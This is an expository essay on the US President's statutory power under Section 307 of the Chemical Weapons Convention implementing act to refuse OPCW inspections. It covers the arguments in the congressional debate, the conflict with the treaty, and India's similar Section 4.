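The President's power to refuse an inspection protects the country's secrets, whereas an owner's right to demand a warrant protects private property from an unjustified search, whatever the property contains. The President can use the power at government sites, where no private owner can object, and at private sites whose owners are willing to let the inspectors in.

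### A request to inspect a defense plant

Suppose a company owns and runs a plant that makes a classified coating for military aircraft. It has never had to declare the plant to the OPCW. Another member state suspects that the plant is producing nerve agent and requests a challenge inspection. The Executive Council does not block the inspection, and at noon on Monday the Secretariat gives the State Department 12 hours' notice, the minimum allowed. The inspectors will land at midnight, and under the treaty they must have access to the plant by noon on Saturday.

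| Time | Who decides | How the request could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before Monday noon | Executive Council | Three quarters of its members vote to stop the inspection |
| Monday, 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. | The company | It withholds consent, and the government then needs a warrant |
| Monday evening to Saturday noon | Justice Department and a judge | The department has too little evidence, or the judge finds no probable cause |
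| Any time before the inspectors enter | The President | The President determines that the inspection may threaten national security |

The plant is private, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts and escorts the inspectors. BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* sets out the rules, which apply to any private site, including one that has never had to file a declaration. The State Department decides when to notify the company. In this example the notice arrives at 2 p.m. on Monday, and the company has four hours to answer it. The notice includes the accusing state's evidence and offers a free government team, if one is available, to help the plant prepare.

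If the company consents, the inspection needs no warrant, but the Defense Department would still be concerned that the inspectors might learn a military secret. The government could rely on managed access, perhaps by covering the coating equipment and restricting what the inspectors' chemical tests report. If the department thought these measures inadequate, it would have to persuade the President to refuse the inspection.

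If the company says no, or does not answer by 6 p.m., BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. They have less than five days before the deadline for access, and the department must convince a judge that there is probable cause to suspect a crime at a plant that works for the US military. If the government is confident that the accusation is false, perhaps because its own staff visit the plant every week, its lawyers could present the foreign government's evidence but could not honestly claim to find it convincing. An innocent plant may therefore be harder to open to inspectors than a guilty one, even though the treaty gives an innocent state a right to clear its name.

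If a judge refused to issue a warrant, the government could offer purchase records or samples from outside the buildings as alternative evidence. If the company cooperated, the inspectors could also take a limited tour without a warrant.

The President can refuse the inspection at any of these stages. If the President refused on Monday afternoon, the company's answer would not matter and the Justice Department would not need to apply for a warrant. A refusal on Thursday could override the company's consent or a warrant, since Section 307 has no exception for either. The State Department would have to consult the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy Departments about implementing the treaty, but Executive Order 13128 does not give these departments a vote on refusals.

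The timing of a refusal would affect how much the inspectors learned. If the President refused before they landed, they might never see the plant. By Thursday they would be at the perimeter, watching traffic and taking samples. Waiting would give the government time to try managed access first, but it would also give the inspectors more to report if the President then refused them entry.

### No published procedure and no known refusal

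President Clinton signed Executive Order 13128 on 25 June 1999 to divide up the work of implementing the treaty. He authorized the Secretary of Commerce to obtain warrants and several departments to help private plants prepare for inspections. The order does not mention refusals. A general clause lets departments perform necessary functions "not otherwise assigned in the Act", but Section 307 of the Act assigns the decision to refuse an inspection to the President. The power therefore appears to have stayed with the President personally, unless a later order delegated it.

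The BIS rules on challenge inspections, as of April 2026, have no step for a presidential refusal. They provide for an inspection with the owner's consent or, failing that, a criminal warrant. For routine inspections, BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* bars anyone from revealing technology under military export controls to the inspectors without US government authorization, and requires companies to tell the American escorts about any such technology they know of. This lets the government protect a particular design while the rest of the visit goes ahead, so a President would seldom need to refuse a routine inspection.

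The Department of the Navy's *SECNAV Instruction 5710.27A* (2018) tells commanders that the US government "has no right of refusal" and must make all reasonable efforts to facilitate a challenge inspection. The instruction covers Navy and Marine Corps bases worldwide, as well as ships, submarines and aircraft. It does not mention Section 307.

The Navy relies on limiting access instead. Inspectors may not enter nuclear propulsion spaces or see certain nuclear data, and a ship will not normally delay its departure just to accommodate them. The office responsible for the Navy's special access programs, which have tighter secrecy rules than ordinary classified work, must prepare those programs to demonstrate compliance without revealing their secrets. The Navy's statement about refusal describes the treaty correctly but understandably omits the President's power under domestic law, since its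 orders are for commanders, who cannot use Section 307 themselves. The omission also means that the Navy prepares its most sensitive sites for inspection without counting on the President to refuse it.

There is no public record of a President using Section 307. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so a President could only have refused other kinds, such as routine visits. A President could have done so without the public knowing, because the act does not require anyone to publish a refusal or report it to Congress. But the Secretariat would know if the United States had turned away one of its teams, and it would be hard to keep that from other members for long.

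As of April 2026, Congress had not amended Section 307, but it had changed the nearby rules on who accompanies inspectors. In 2000 it dropped the requirement for an FBI agent at chemical weapons destruction plants, and in 2001 it allowed contractors to join the escorts at government facilities.

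## The case for the refusal power

Supporters of the refusal power in Section 307 hardly argued for it in public, so the case for it has to draw partly on what they said about other things. It consists of four arguments:

- Inspectors could learn secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
- A hostile government could request inspections in order to probe defense plants.
- A President must be able to protect the country whatever a treaty says.
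- A power held in reserve does no harm.

Clinton administration officials defended Section 307 itself with the last argument and a version of the second. The other arguments come mainly from people who were criticizing the treaty as a whole or asking for different safeguards.

### What supporters of the bill said

No senator defended the refusal power when the Senate debated the Iran sanctions bill on 22 May 1998, although Joseph Biden, Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman all criticized it. According to the Congressional Record (1998), Jon Kyl said he knew of no objection to the chemical weapons part of the bill and offered to answer questions about it. He praised its protections for citizens and businesses "in terms of search and seizure and takings", meaning the rules on warrants and on compensation for lost property, but did not mention the refusal power.

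Kyl also put two letters from industry into the record. The Chemical Manufacturers Association called the legislation a "reasonable approach" to meeting the country's obligations and protecting companies, without singling out the refusal power. The American Forest & Paper Association listed provisions that mattered to its members, including one that would keep employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration off the inspections. It did not list the refusal power. Smithson says the chemical industry never asked Congress or the administration to reduce the monitoring of its plants.

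Opponents of the treaty objected to inspections in general. In a 1996 Heritage Foundation paper, Baker Spring warned that more than 7,700 American production facilities might face reporting and inspection, at a direct cost of up to $200 million a year, while determined cheats escaped detection. Heritage's 1994 paper proposed a new treaty that would let the United States keep some chemical weapons and exempt it from intrusive inspections. These are reasons to stay out of the convention rather than reasons to let the president refuse inspections, which would not make foreign cheating easier to detect and would save companies little of the cost.

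### Could inspectors learn military secrets?

During the ratification debate, Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that inspectors might spy. In the Congressional Record (1997), he says the United States would be justified in suspecting that inspectors from states like Iran were "intent on gaining access to classified or confidential business information". He wanted a firm policy of rejecting inspectors from such countries, but did not ask for a power to reject inspections. The Senate removed the condition that would have imposed that policy.

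A defender of Section 307 could build on Grams's point by arguing that nationality is a poor guide to who is spying, since a hostile intelligence service could recruit an inspector from a friendly country. If the government cannot tell which inspector is the risk, it can fully protect itself only by keeping the whole team out.

Congress clearly expected that information might leak. Condition 5 of the Senate's resolution barred the government from giving intelligence to the OPCW unless, among other safeguards, officials determined that a leak would cause "no more than minimal damage" to national security. Condition 3 called for an independent office within the OPCW to check every year that the organization stored confidential information securely. After the first year, the United States was to withhold half of its regular contribution until that office existed.

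Under Section 103 of the implementing bill, as printed in the Congressional Record for May 1997, a company could seek compensation if an inspector took its secrets. Once the company presented a basic case, the government had to disprove it. The bill also imposed at least ten years of sanctions on any inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped expose the secrets.

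These measures show that fear of spying went well beyond the treaty's opponents, and that Congress had other ways to deal with it. But compensation works better for commercial secrets than for military ones, because money can make up for a manufacturer's lost sales but can't restore the advantage of an aircraft coating once a rival air force knows the formula. The government has to prevent leaks of such military secrets, and the question is whether managed access can do so.

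Britain's practice inspections found no government building too sensitive for some form of access, which is strong evidence against the claim that some sites must stay closed altogether. But that result depended on careful preparation. Staff who have rehearsed can decide in advance what to cover and which route the visitors will take. A plant that has never expected inspectors might have only five days to work this out, and one mistake could expose a secret.

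American escorts tightly controlled the first real inspections in the United States, which began in June 1997. Smithson reports that when one team brought the wrong electrical adapter, its hosts refused to lend it another or let it buy one nearby, because the replacement would not be approved equipment. Escorts once turned away equipment because the paperwork used a different name for the tape sealing it. Some officials called their escort procedures "rules of engagement", a term for dealing with an enemy in battle. Inspectors consistently gave the United States the lowest of their three grades for cooperation.

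These visits show that the government could hold inspectors to very narrow limits without refusing them entry. However, they were routine visits, many of them to chemical weapons sites, so they do not prove that an aircraft plant could protect its secrets in a challenge inspection.

In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), Smithson wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence community, which are responsible for most of the country's secrets, had also accepted the treaty and its inspection rules. Their agreement matters because they had the most to lose. Smithson called the fears of some members of Congress "false", but that is too strong, since an agency can support a treaty as a whole and still worry about a few of its own sites.

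The risk is probably greatest where the secret is a chemical, such as a rocket propellant or a coating that absorbs radar. Staff can cover a machine, but the inspectors need to find out what chemicals the plant makes. If the accusation concerns a new, unlisted nerve agent, an analysis limited to listed chemicals will not settle the matter, and a fuller analysis might reveal the secret formula.

Even here, the United States has other protections. According to Smithson, many governments had backed changes that "dumbed down" the inspectors' field instruments, and the Secretariat's database of chemicals was incomplete. The ban on sending samples abroad is another protection, though Biden argues in the Congressional Record that it would help foreign spies by telling them which laboratories to target. But those laboratories are under American control, and the government can guard them. A real risk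 remains at a small number of sites, mostly those with secret chemistry or too little time to prepare.

### Could a hostile government use inspections to probe defense plants?

A government that wanted to learn about an American weapons plant could accuse the plant of making nerve agent. Even if the inspectors found nothing, their visit could interrupt production for days and bring foreigners with sampling equipment to the fence. Some executive branch officials defended Section 307 on roughly these grounds, arguing, according to Smithson, that it would protect American interests if another country made a frivolous request.

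Smithson answered that the treaty already deters and punishes abuse, and Domenici said the same in the Senate in 1998. The treaty's protections apply at three stages:

| Stage | Protection against abuse | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | The Executive Council can stop a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope | It needs a three-quarters vote within 12 hours |
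| During the inspection | Inspectors may not seek information clearly unrelated to the accusation, and the United States can reject the accuser's observer | A dishonest inspector may still notice and remember things |
| After the inspection | The Council can consider making an abusive accuser pay towards the cost | The Council must first find abuse, and the payment may be small |

Defenders of the refusal power can reasonably reply that the first of these protections, the Council's vote, would probably stop only crude abuse. Roughly ten abstentions are enough to keep the Council from blocking a request. Some members may be allies of the accuser, and others may not want to take sides on a few hours' notice. A careful government could also make a false accusation look serious by attaching genuine purchase records and satellite photographs, since many defense plants buy toxic chemicals for legitimate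 reasons.

The financial penalty is also a weak deterrent, because a government that expected to learn how a stealth aircraft works would willingly pay for the inspectors' flights and hotels.

The rules on who enters the plant and who sees the results offer better protection. The accuser's own citizens cannot serve on the team, and the United States can have unrelated secrets removed from the final report, so the accuser would need a dishonest inspector from another country or a leak from the Secretariat to learn those secrets. It would also have little control over who was on the team, have to make its accusation in front of the whole Council, and invite a request to inspect its own plants in return. Recruiting an employee would probably be a simpler way to spy on the plant.

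A refusal could itself reveal information. If another government requested inspections of several plants and the President refused only one, that government would learn which plant the United States most wanted to hide. With managed access, the United States could admit inspectors to all of them and reveal less about which mattered most.

No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so these protections are untested, but the harassment that officials feared has not happened. Its absence cannot be credited to Section 307, because members that the section does not protect have not been harassed either.

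### Must a President be able to refuse whatever a treaty says?

The argument from the President's duty does not depend on how likely spying or harassment is. The treaty's drafters could not foresee every danger, and someone has to make the final decision when one arises. On this view, an elected President who answers to the country should make it, rather than a council of foreign governments in The Hague.

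Critics of the treaty made related points about sovereignty before the Senate voted. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1996 article in a newsletter of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, called the treaty an "unprecedented abrogation" of national control over trade and military affairs. Spring objected that it treated all nations alike and ignored America's special role in global security. Their reasoning could support Section 307, though neither was defending it, as its text appeared only in 1997.

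The treaty's timetable strengthens the argument. Article XVI lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but only with 90 days' notice. Inspectors must have access within about five days. A President who learned that an inspection would expose a vital secret could not withdraw in time to stop the inspection.

Putting the power in a statute, Section 307, also gives the President a domestic legal basis for using it. Under the US Constitution, treaties are part of federal law, so a President who turned inspectors away without permission from Congress might be accused of breaking American law as well as the treaty. Section 307 does not change what the United States owes the other members, and Biden told the Senate that, "with few exceptions", denying a properly authorized inspection would violate the convention.

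But every other government could make the same argument. Each has a duty to protect its people, and if that duty justified refusing inspections, no member could rely on access to another's sites. The United States also exercised its sovereignty when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The President and the Senate had the chance to weigh the danger of inspections at home against the value of inspections abroad, and they accepted the duty to admit inspectors.

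The argument justifies at most a power to refuse inspections in emergencies, when an inspection would do grave harm and only refusal could prevent it. But Section 307 requires only that an inspection "may pose a threat".

### "Boilerplate" that nobody would use

Clinton administration officials made a more modest case. According to Smithson, some in the executive branch said the provision was "simply boilerplate language", meaning standard legal wording, to protect the country against frivolous requests. Others said it was harmless because no President would ever use it. Domenici similarly says in the Congressional Record that the White House was calling the provision "harmless" because it did not intend to invoke it. Both accounts come from critics, and neither names an official.

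The two defenses are hard to reconcile. If no President will ever use the provision, it cannot protect the country against frivolous requests.

A better version of the argument would compare the power to insurance. A President could intend to admit every inspection team and still want a way to prevent a disaster, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This is a reasonable argument, but the power could do harm even if no President used it. Domenici and Smithson thought other countries would copy Section 307. Whether the power is harmless therefore depends on how those countries respond, as well as on what American Presidents intend.

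The administration also had a reason to play down the provision. The United States was violating the treaty because it had no implementing law. Biden said officials had assured senators that passing the bill mattered more than "correcting the faults in it", and he described the legislation as a compromise between supporters and opponents of the treaty. Officials who called the refusal power harmless may have been explaining why they could accept it, and may not have believed that the country needed it.

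### How much power the risks justify

The evidence supports concern about a limited group of sites, mainly those where managed access might fail to hide a military secret, but Section 307 covers any facility in the United States. Most sites inspectors visit are not in that limited group. Smithson reports that by mid-June 1999 the Secretariat had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, including 120 at commercial plants.

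The fear of harassment does not justify a power to refuse routine inspections, because the Secretariat chooses the sites and a hostile government cannot pick the target. The fear of spying applies to routine inspections, but only where a plant has a secret that matters to national security. An ordinary pesticide factory's secrets are trade secrets, which the act protects in other ways.

A power that matched the risk would cover only sites with classified work. The President would have to determine that managed access could not protect the secret, and the government would have to offer the inspectors other evidence of compliance. Even this narrower power would conflict with Article IX in a challenge inspection, but the President could refuse inspections at far fewer sites, and the accusing government would get some answer to its accusation.

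Such limits matter because officials sometimes give a respectable reason for restricting inspectors to hide the real one. Smithson reports that Americans cited health and safety when they refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, but privately conceded that their real concern was that the weights would reveal inaccuracies in the US declaration. A President could cite national security in the same way under Section 307, which requires no evidence for the claim.

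## The case against the refusal power

A President who used Section 307 to refuse a challenge inspection would comply with American law but violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics also expected other governments to copy the power, which would leave the United States poorly placed to object when a country it suspected kept inspectors out.

### Why a refusal would break the treaty

Article IX obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection, and Article XXII bars reservations to the articles, so no member can exempt itself from that duty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules for treaties, also requires states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and forbids them to use domestic law to justify a failure to do so (Article 27). The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. Both rules bind it anyway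 because they are also part of customary international law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Congress enacted Section 307 after the United States had joined, and the government never presented it to the other members, so it is not a reservation and Article XXII does not make it unlawful. But this does not help a President who wants to refuse an inspection, because Article XXII would have prohibited a reservation to the same effect, and a domestic law can't reduce US obligations to other countries.

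China addressed a similar concern in an April 1997 declaration that other governments could read and object to. According to the Verdragenbank's record, China insisted that members must not abuse challenge inspections or compromise security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. The declaration went less far than Section 307, because Article IX already allows a state to protect unrelated secrets while it lets the inspectors in.

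The United States would breach the convention when a President turned inspectors away, not when Congress passed the law. Section 307 permits a refusal but never requires one, so a President can obey both the statute and the convention by admitting every team. Some critics don't make this distinction. Leklem, for example, wrote in 1998 that the refusal power and the ban on sending samples abroad both violate the letter and intent of the convention. That is a fairer description of the sample ban, because the government could not agree to send a sample to a foreign laboratory without breaking its own law. The Congressional Research Service was more careful in 2003. It found nothing in the convention that permits a state to deny an inspection, and reported the critics' view that a denial could put the United States in non-compliance.

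An American court would probably uphold a refusal even if it violated the convention. When a treaty and a federal statute conflict, US courts apply the later of the two, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), and Section 307 is later than the convention. The Court also observed in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that the convention has no force in domestic law without legislation from Congress. Neither rule changes the United States' obligation to the other members to allow the inspection.

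### Could a President refuse within the treaty?

Defenders of Section 307 could argue from its opening phrase, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", that Congress authorized only refusals that the treaty allows. A Supreme Court rule dating from the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804 supports them. Under that rule, judges should not read a statute as violating international law if they can reasonably read it another way.

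On that reading, however, the President could refuse very little. Under Part X, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state may decline to let inspectors fly over the site, turn away the accuser's observer, or insist that the team leave after 84 hours. Pete Domenici told the Senate that the treaty allows two routine inspections a year at an industrial plant, so a President could presumably refuse a third. None of these refusals would let a President turn away a valid challenge inspection.

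Even if the President knew for certain that an aircraft plant made no chemical weapons, the other members would need an inspection to find out, because a guilty government would also say that its plant was innocent. A defender might stretch the phrase "consistent with the objective" further to cover a refusal in this case, by arguing that keeping inspectors out would do nothing to delay the elimination of chemical weapons. But the treaty requires access within 108 hours whether or not the suspicion is correct.

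The phrase could still influence how a President used the power. If the government kept inspectors out of one building but let them test the soil around it and showed them the plant's purchase records, it could plausibly claim to be following the managed access rules. It could not make that claim if it closed the whole site and offered no alternative. Section 307 permits either course, so the opening phrase allows a President to stay within the treaty but doesn't ensure that one will.

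Necessity is another excuse under international law. A state may be excused for breaking an obligation if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm the essential interests of the states owed that obligation. A refusal that kept a vital military secret from exposure might conceivably qualify. The government would have to show that managed access could not have protected the secret, which Section 307 does not require. Britain's practice inspections suggest that managed access usually can protect such secrets.

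### The prediction that others would copy it

According to the Congressional Record, Joseph Biden predicted in the Senate on 22 May 1998 that the provision would encourage other countries to deny inspections on security grounds even if no President ever used it. He was sure that China and Iran, among others, would "seize upon the precedent".

Domenici compared the American position with that of Saddam Hussein, who had tried to keep UN weapons inspectors out of his presidential palaces, presumably for similar reasons, Domenici said. Iraq had also hidden a weapons program from the inspectors who monitored its nuclear industry, and Domenici saw challenge inspections as the way to prevent that from happening again. The chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions, and he concluded that they protected governments that wanted to cheat.

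In her 1999 essay, Amy Smithson expected some governments to follow the American example because they would not accept a stricter standard than the United States had set for itself, and others to follow it in order to hide banned work. A year earlier, in Issues in Science and Technology, she had warned that the exemptions would "backfire" when another country denied an American request for an inspection.

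In 2001 Tucker called the refusal power the "most damaging" of the exemptions in the implementing legislation and used Iran as his example. US intelligence officials had told Congress that Iran still held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, in breach of the treaty. The United States would be in a weak position to complain if it requested an inspection and Iran refused on security grounds. Tucker also reported that India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate the American exemptions.

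The United States had never requested an inspection of Iran. Tucker speculated that it might not want to reveal its intelligence, or might fear that Iran would demand an inspection in return. If the second explanation is correct, it suggests that the refusal power gave the United States little reassurance, because a government that felt free to refuse a retaliatory inspection would have no reason to fear one.

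An obvious objection to the prediction is that a government with a secret stock of nerve agent would want to keep inspectors out even if the United States repealed Section 307. The American example matters more to the governments that would have to respond to a refusal. As the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains, the Executive Council normally needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28 out of 41, to decide a matter of substance. If 14 members abstained or voted no, the Council could not formally ask the refusing state to put matters right. Some members will always be reluctant to condemn an ally or a trading partner, and Section 307 would give them a respectable excuse, because the accused government would be claiming a power that the American President also has.

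The United States had already missed a treaty deadline, declaring its chemical industry three years late. According to Tucker, other countries that had missed the deadline, including Iran, were "only too happy to hide behind the U.S. example". This supports the critics, but the comparison is imperfect because the late declaration was an actual violation that lasted for years, while no President is known to have used Section 307.

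For the same reason, Smithson probably went too far when she wrote that the United States would have "little recourse" against a country that cited national security. American diplomats could truthfully say that Article IX binds every party and that their government had never refused a challenge inspection. But they would be asking other governments to accept a rule to which Congress had made an exception.

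The critics thought this was an especially bad bargain for the United States, because it had more to gain from inspections abroad than to fear from inspections at home. Biden noted that American troops serve all over the world and would be safer if possible enemies had no chemical weapons. The United States also had little to hide. In 1985, long before the treaty existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's stockpile. In Condition 13, the Senate had told the President to seek challenge inspections of countries whose violations threatened American security. Section 307 makes it easier for those countries to resist such requests.

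### Remarks about refusals and remarks about samples

Critics usually attacked the refusal power together with the sample ban and a rule that reduced the number of chemical plants companies had to declare. As a result, some of the most quotable remarks from the debate are not about refusals.

| Critic | On the refusal power | On other parts of the legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | Other countries will use it as a precedent for denying inspections | The sample ban "opens a huge loophole" and could leave a "stain upon our collective conscience" |
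| Domenici | It "opens the door" for other nations and makes cheats harder to catch | On the declaration rule: the US cannot hold others to standards it will not meet |
| Smithson | It negates the duty to accept challenge inspections | The sample ban could deprive inspectors of their strongest evidence |
| Tucker | It is the most damaging exemption | The sample ban and the declaration rule also set a bad example |
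| José Bustani | No separate remark; he criticized restrictions on inspections in general | Two countries told him they would copy the sample ban |

Domenici's remark about standards concerned mixtures of chemicals. American officials and companies had agreed that a mixture containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical was too dilute to declare. The legislation raised the limit to 80%, which exempted many more plants from declaring. Smithson later quoted the remark as a judgment on American conduct as a whole. Domenici's point was narrower, but his reasoning applies equally well to refusals.

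Smithson reports that Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who was then the OPCW's Director-General, told the *New York Times* in May 1998 that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the convention. The two governments that spoke to him about copying the United States meant the sample ban. Their comments show that other countries were watching American law closely, but not that either government planned to refuse inspections. Leklem offers better evidence of the OPCW's view of the refusal power, reporting the same month that its officials were "especially concerned" about both that power and the sample ban.

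### Repeal, or a promise not to use it

Smithson wanted the United States to delete the three exemptions from its law. Tucker also favored repeal, but he doubted that conservative members of Congress would give up all three. As a fallback, he suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use the refusal power while in office. Tucker argued that the United States could then request a challenge inspection without the risk that the other country would claim the same right to refuse. He wanted the United States to request one within a year, or help an ally do so, and to prepare for an inspection at home in return.

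A public promise by the President not to use the refusal power would not have needed a vote in Congress. It would also have tested the claim by Clinton's officials that the power was harmless because no President would use it. If they were right, a President would have lost almost nothing by making the promise.

However, Tucker expected too much of a promise by Bush. It would not have bound his successors, and Bush could have broken it without violating any American law. Section 307 would have remained law, and an accused government could still have cited it as an excuse. The promise would have weakened that excuse, but only repeal or a binding amendment could have removed it.

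To address the sample ban, American officials suggested buying one or more mobile laboratories for the OPCW, so that inspectors could analyze samples without sending them abroad. Smithson thought this unlikely to work, since the laboratories were not on the list of approved equipment and the OPCW had not accredited them. No equipment could solve the problem of refusals, because inspectors would not be allowed in to use it.

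Neither repeal nor the promise came about. When Clinton signed the legislation in October 1998, Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) reported that experts worried about the power to block challenge inspections. Many of the treaty's supporters hoped that the next Congress would change the law, but by the summer of 1999 it had not taken up any legislation on the convention, according to Woolf's *Arms Control in the 106th Congress*. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that people had suggested new legislation but nobody had introduced any. Supporters were still lobbying in 2003 against what they called the "treaty-breaking" sections. Section 307 remained unchanged in the U.S. Code in April 2026, and there is no public record of any President promising not to use it.

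The critics' best opportunity to oppose the refusal power came before the law passed, but Domenici and Biden both supported the implementing legislation despite their objections because the United States was violating the treaty without it. After it passed, no deadline forced Congress to return to the subject. Woolf observed that few members paid attention to arms control agreements, and that a growing share of those who did thought such agreements harmed American security. Because there was no challenge inspection to refuse, the power also never caused a dispute that might have renewed their interest.

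Bustani lost his post in 2002 after a campaign led by the Bush administration. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration complained of his management and his "disdain" for the OPCW's governing body, so his removal does not appear to have been over his criticism of the exemptions. Legal scholars later examined an actual violation, the American failure to destroy its chemical weapons by the treaty's deadline.

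## What other countries did in response

In August 2000, less than two years after Congress enacted Section 307, India passed a law that allows its government to refuse some chemical weapons inspections. India is the only other country confirmed to have adopted a refusal power like the American one, although critics had expected several to.

### India's Section 4

Under Section 4 of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, the central government "may deny the request" to inspect a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests. India ratified the convention in September 1996, but Section 4 and most of the Act did not take effect until 1 July 2005.

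| | Section 307 (United States) | Section 4 (India) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The President | The central government |
| Test | The inspection "may pose a threat" | The government considers the inspection to be "against the interest" of the country |
| Interests it protects | National security | National security or economic interests |
| Places it covers | Any facility in the country | A chemical weapons production facility |
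| Mentions the goal of eliminating chemical weapons | Yes | No |
| Requires reasons or alternative evidence | No | No |

The "economic interests" ground goes further than Section 307. An Indian government could refuse an inspection just because it would expose a profitable process or interrupt production. In October 1998, Disarmament Diplomacy reported a concern that states might copy the American provisions to limit intrusion into their chemical industries. India could use this part of Section 4 for that purpose.

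But Section 4 covers far fewer places. The Act does not define "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", and Section 2 gives undefined terms their meaning in the convention. Roughly, the convention defines the term as equipment or buildings designed, built or used at any time since 1946 to make chemical agents for weapons or to fill munitions with them. Neither a missile factory nor an ordinary pesticide plant fits this definition. To keep inspectors out of either one under Section 4, the Indian government would have to call it a chemical weapons plant, which is the accusation it would want to rebut. The drafters may have meant any site that another country accuses of making chemical weapons. That would cover many challenge inspections, but the text has no word such as "alleged" or "suspected".

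The plants that clearly fit the definition are those India declared in 1997, which the treaty already required it to open to regular inspection. Patel (2015), in *The state practice of India and the development of international law*, reports that India converted these plants into facilities for destroying its weapons and announced in March 2009 that the destruction was complete. If courts read Section 4 literally, it has covered little since then.

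Section 3 of the Act also gives the treaty provisions in its Schedule the force of law in India. In the Lok Sabha's *Discussion on the Chemical Weapons Convention Bill, 2000* (2000), the record of the debate in India's lower house, opposition member Mani Shankar Aiyar described the Schedule as the text of the convention. If he was right, Indian law contains both the duty to admit inspectors and a power to turn them away. A court would probably apply Section 4, the more specific rule, at chemical weapons production facilities and the treaty everywhere else. The Indian government would then have less legal power than a US President to keep inspectors out of a secret aircraft plant.

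India also planned to answer abusive accusations through the OPCW. Its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention is the office that deals with the OPCW, and its duties include managing challenge inspections and countering any "frivolous or defamatory request" by another state.

### Did India copy the American law?

The timing suggests that Section 307 influenced India's bill. The Indian government published the bill in May 2000, about nineteen months after Section 307 became law. Indian politicians had been following events in Washington. Aiyar told the Lok Sabha that the government had held back the bill until the United States ratified the convention.

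The wording is some further evidence that the Indian drafter started from the American statute. Both laws refer to denying a "request" for an inspection, a word that fits Section 4 poorly. The treaty provides for systematic inspections of chemical weapons production facilities, which the Technical Secretariat carries out without a request from another member. The drafter could easily have kept the word from the American statute, but could also have had challenge inspections in mind, for which "request" is the treaty's own term.

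The debate of 16 August 2000 does not settle the question. Nobody mentioned the American refusal power, and the house approved Section 4 without discussion. G. M. Banatwalla, who moved six amendments to the bill, cited the US Senate's claim of a right to attach reservations, but he did so to argue that the Indian parliament should approve any future changes to the treaty, not to defend a power to refuse inspections. He also praised the convention for treating all its members equally.

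Rupchand Pal came closest to the subject. He said people were saying that the government could not allow inspections that affected national security, and he complained of reports that some inspections took place without the government's permission. Suresh Prabhu, the minister in charge of the bill, did not respond to this in his reply. The upper house had passed the bill earlier in the same session, so someone may have explained Section 4 there.

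Several members suspected the government of rushing the bill through to please the United States before the prime minister's visit the following month. Prabhu denied this, as the Indian news site Rediff also reported. If the members were right, Section 4 would have been a convenient way to keep some control over inspections, because American officials could hardly object to a power their own President had.

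India also had its own reasons to want such a clause. It told the United Nations in 1989 that it possessed no chemical weapons and repeated this in a joint declaration with Pakistan in 1992, but in 1997 it declared a stockpile to the OPCW. Patel describes the details of its destruction program as highly confidential. A government with this history might well have wanted to keep inspectors out of its former weapons plants even without an American example. This would explain why Section 4 covers only production facilities, a limit that Section 307 does not contain.

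India's drafters therefore probably knew of the US president's power to refuse inspections and felt freer to write their own because of it. But their version reflects Indian concerns, and no Indian official is on record as citing the American law.

### Russia and other possible imitators

The evidence about Russia is much weaker. Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the American exemptions, but he did not identify a Russian bill or specify which exemptions Russia wanted. He was right about India, which had passed Section 4 the previous August. That makes his report about Russia more believable, but it does not show that Russia adopted a power to refuse inspections.

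Smithson later reported in the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004) that Russia, China, India and even some American allies had threatened to copy the exemptions unless the United States changed them. She did not name the allies or distinguish the refusal power from the ban on sending samples abroad. India had by then done more than threaten. The threats may have been a way to press Washington to repeal its exemptions rather than a plan to adopt them.

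Neither Tucker nor Smithson quotes a refusal clause from the laws of Russia, China, South Korea, Pakistan or Iran. Such clauses could still exist, because more than 100 of the treaty's 183 members had not yet told the OPCW what they had done to carry it out domestically, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). Some governments may also see no need for one. A President might want permission from Congress before breaking a treaty, but a government that faces no independent courts or legislature can turn inspectors away without a statute.

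When Iran ratified the convention in November 1997, it declared that it reserved the right to withdraw if the treaty's rules did not apply equally to all members. Withdrawing would be more drastic than refusing one inspection, but it would at least follow a procedure that the treaty allows.

### What governments copied during inspections

There is better evidence that other governments imitated how Americans treated inspectors who had already arrived. When the treaty took effect, the United States had the only working destruction program and the most military sites to inspect, so other governments could watch what American escorts did before having to receive inspectors themselves.

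One dispute was over how many munitions inspectors could mark with tamperproof tags. Inspectors wanted enough tags to choose weapons at random for sampling and to track the stockpile until its destruction. American officials worried about the cost and delay of sampling and proposed tagging only two munitions in each storage magazine. The two sides later settled on three. According to Smithson, Russia and South Korea then repeated the American reasons for limiting tags and samples "virtually word for word".

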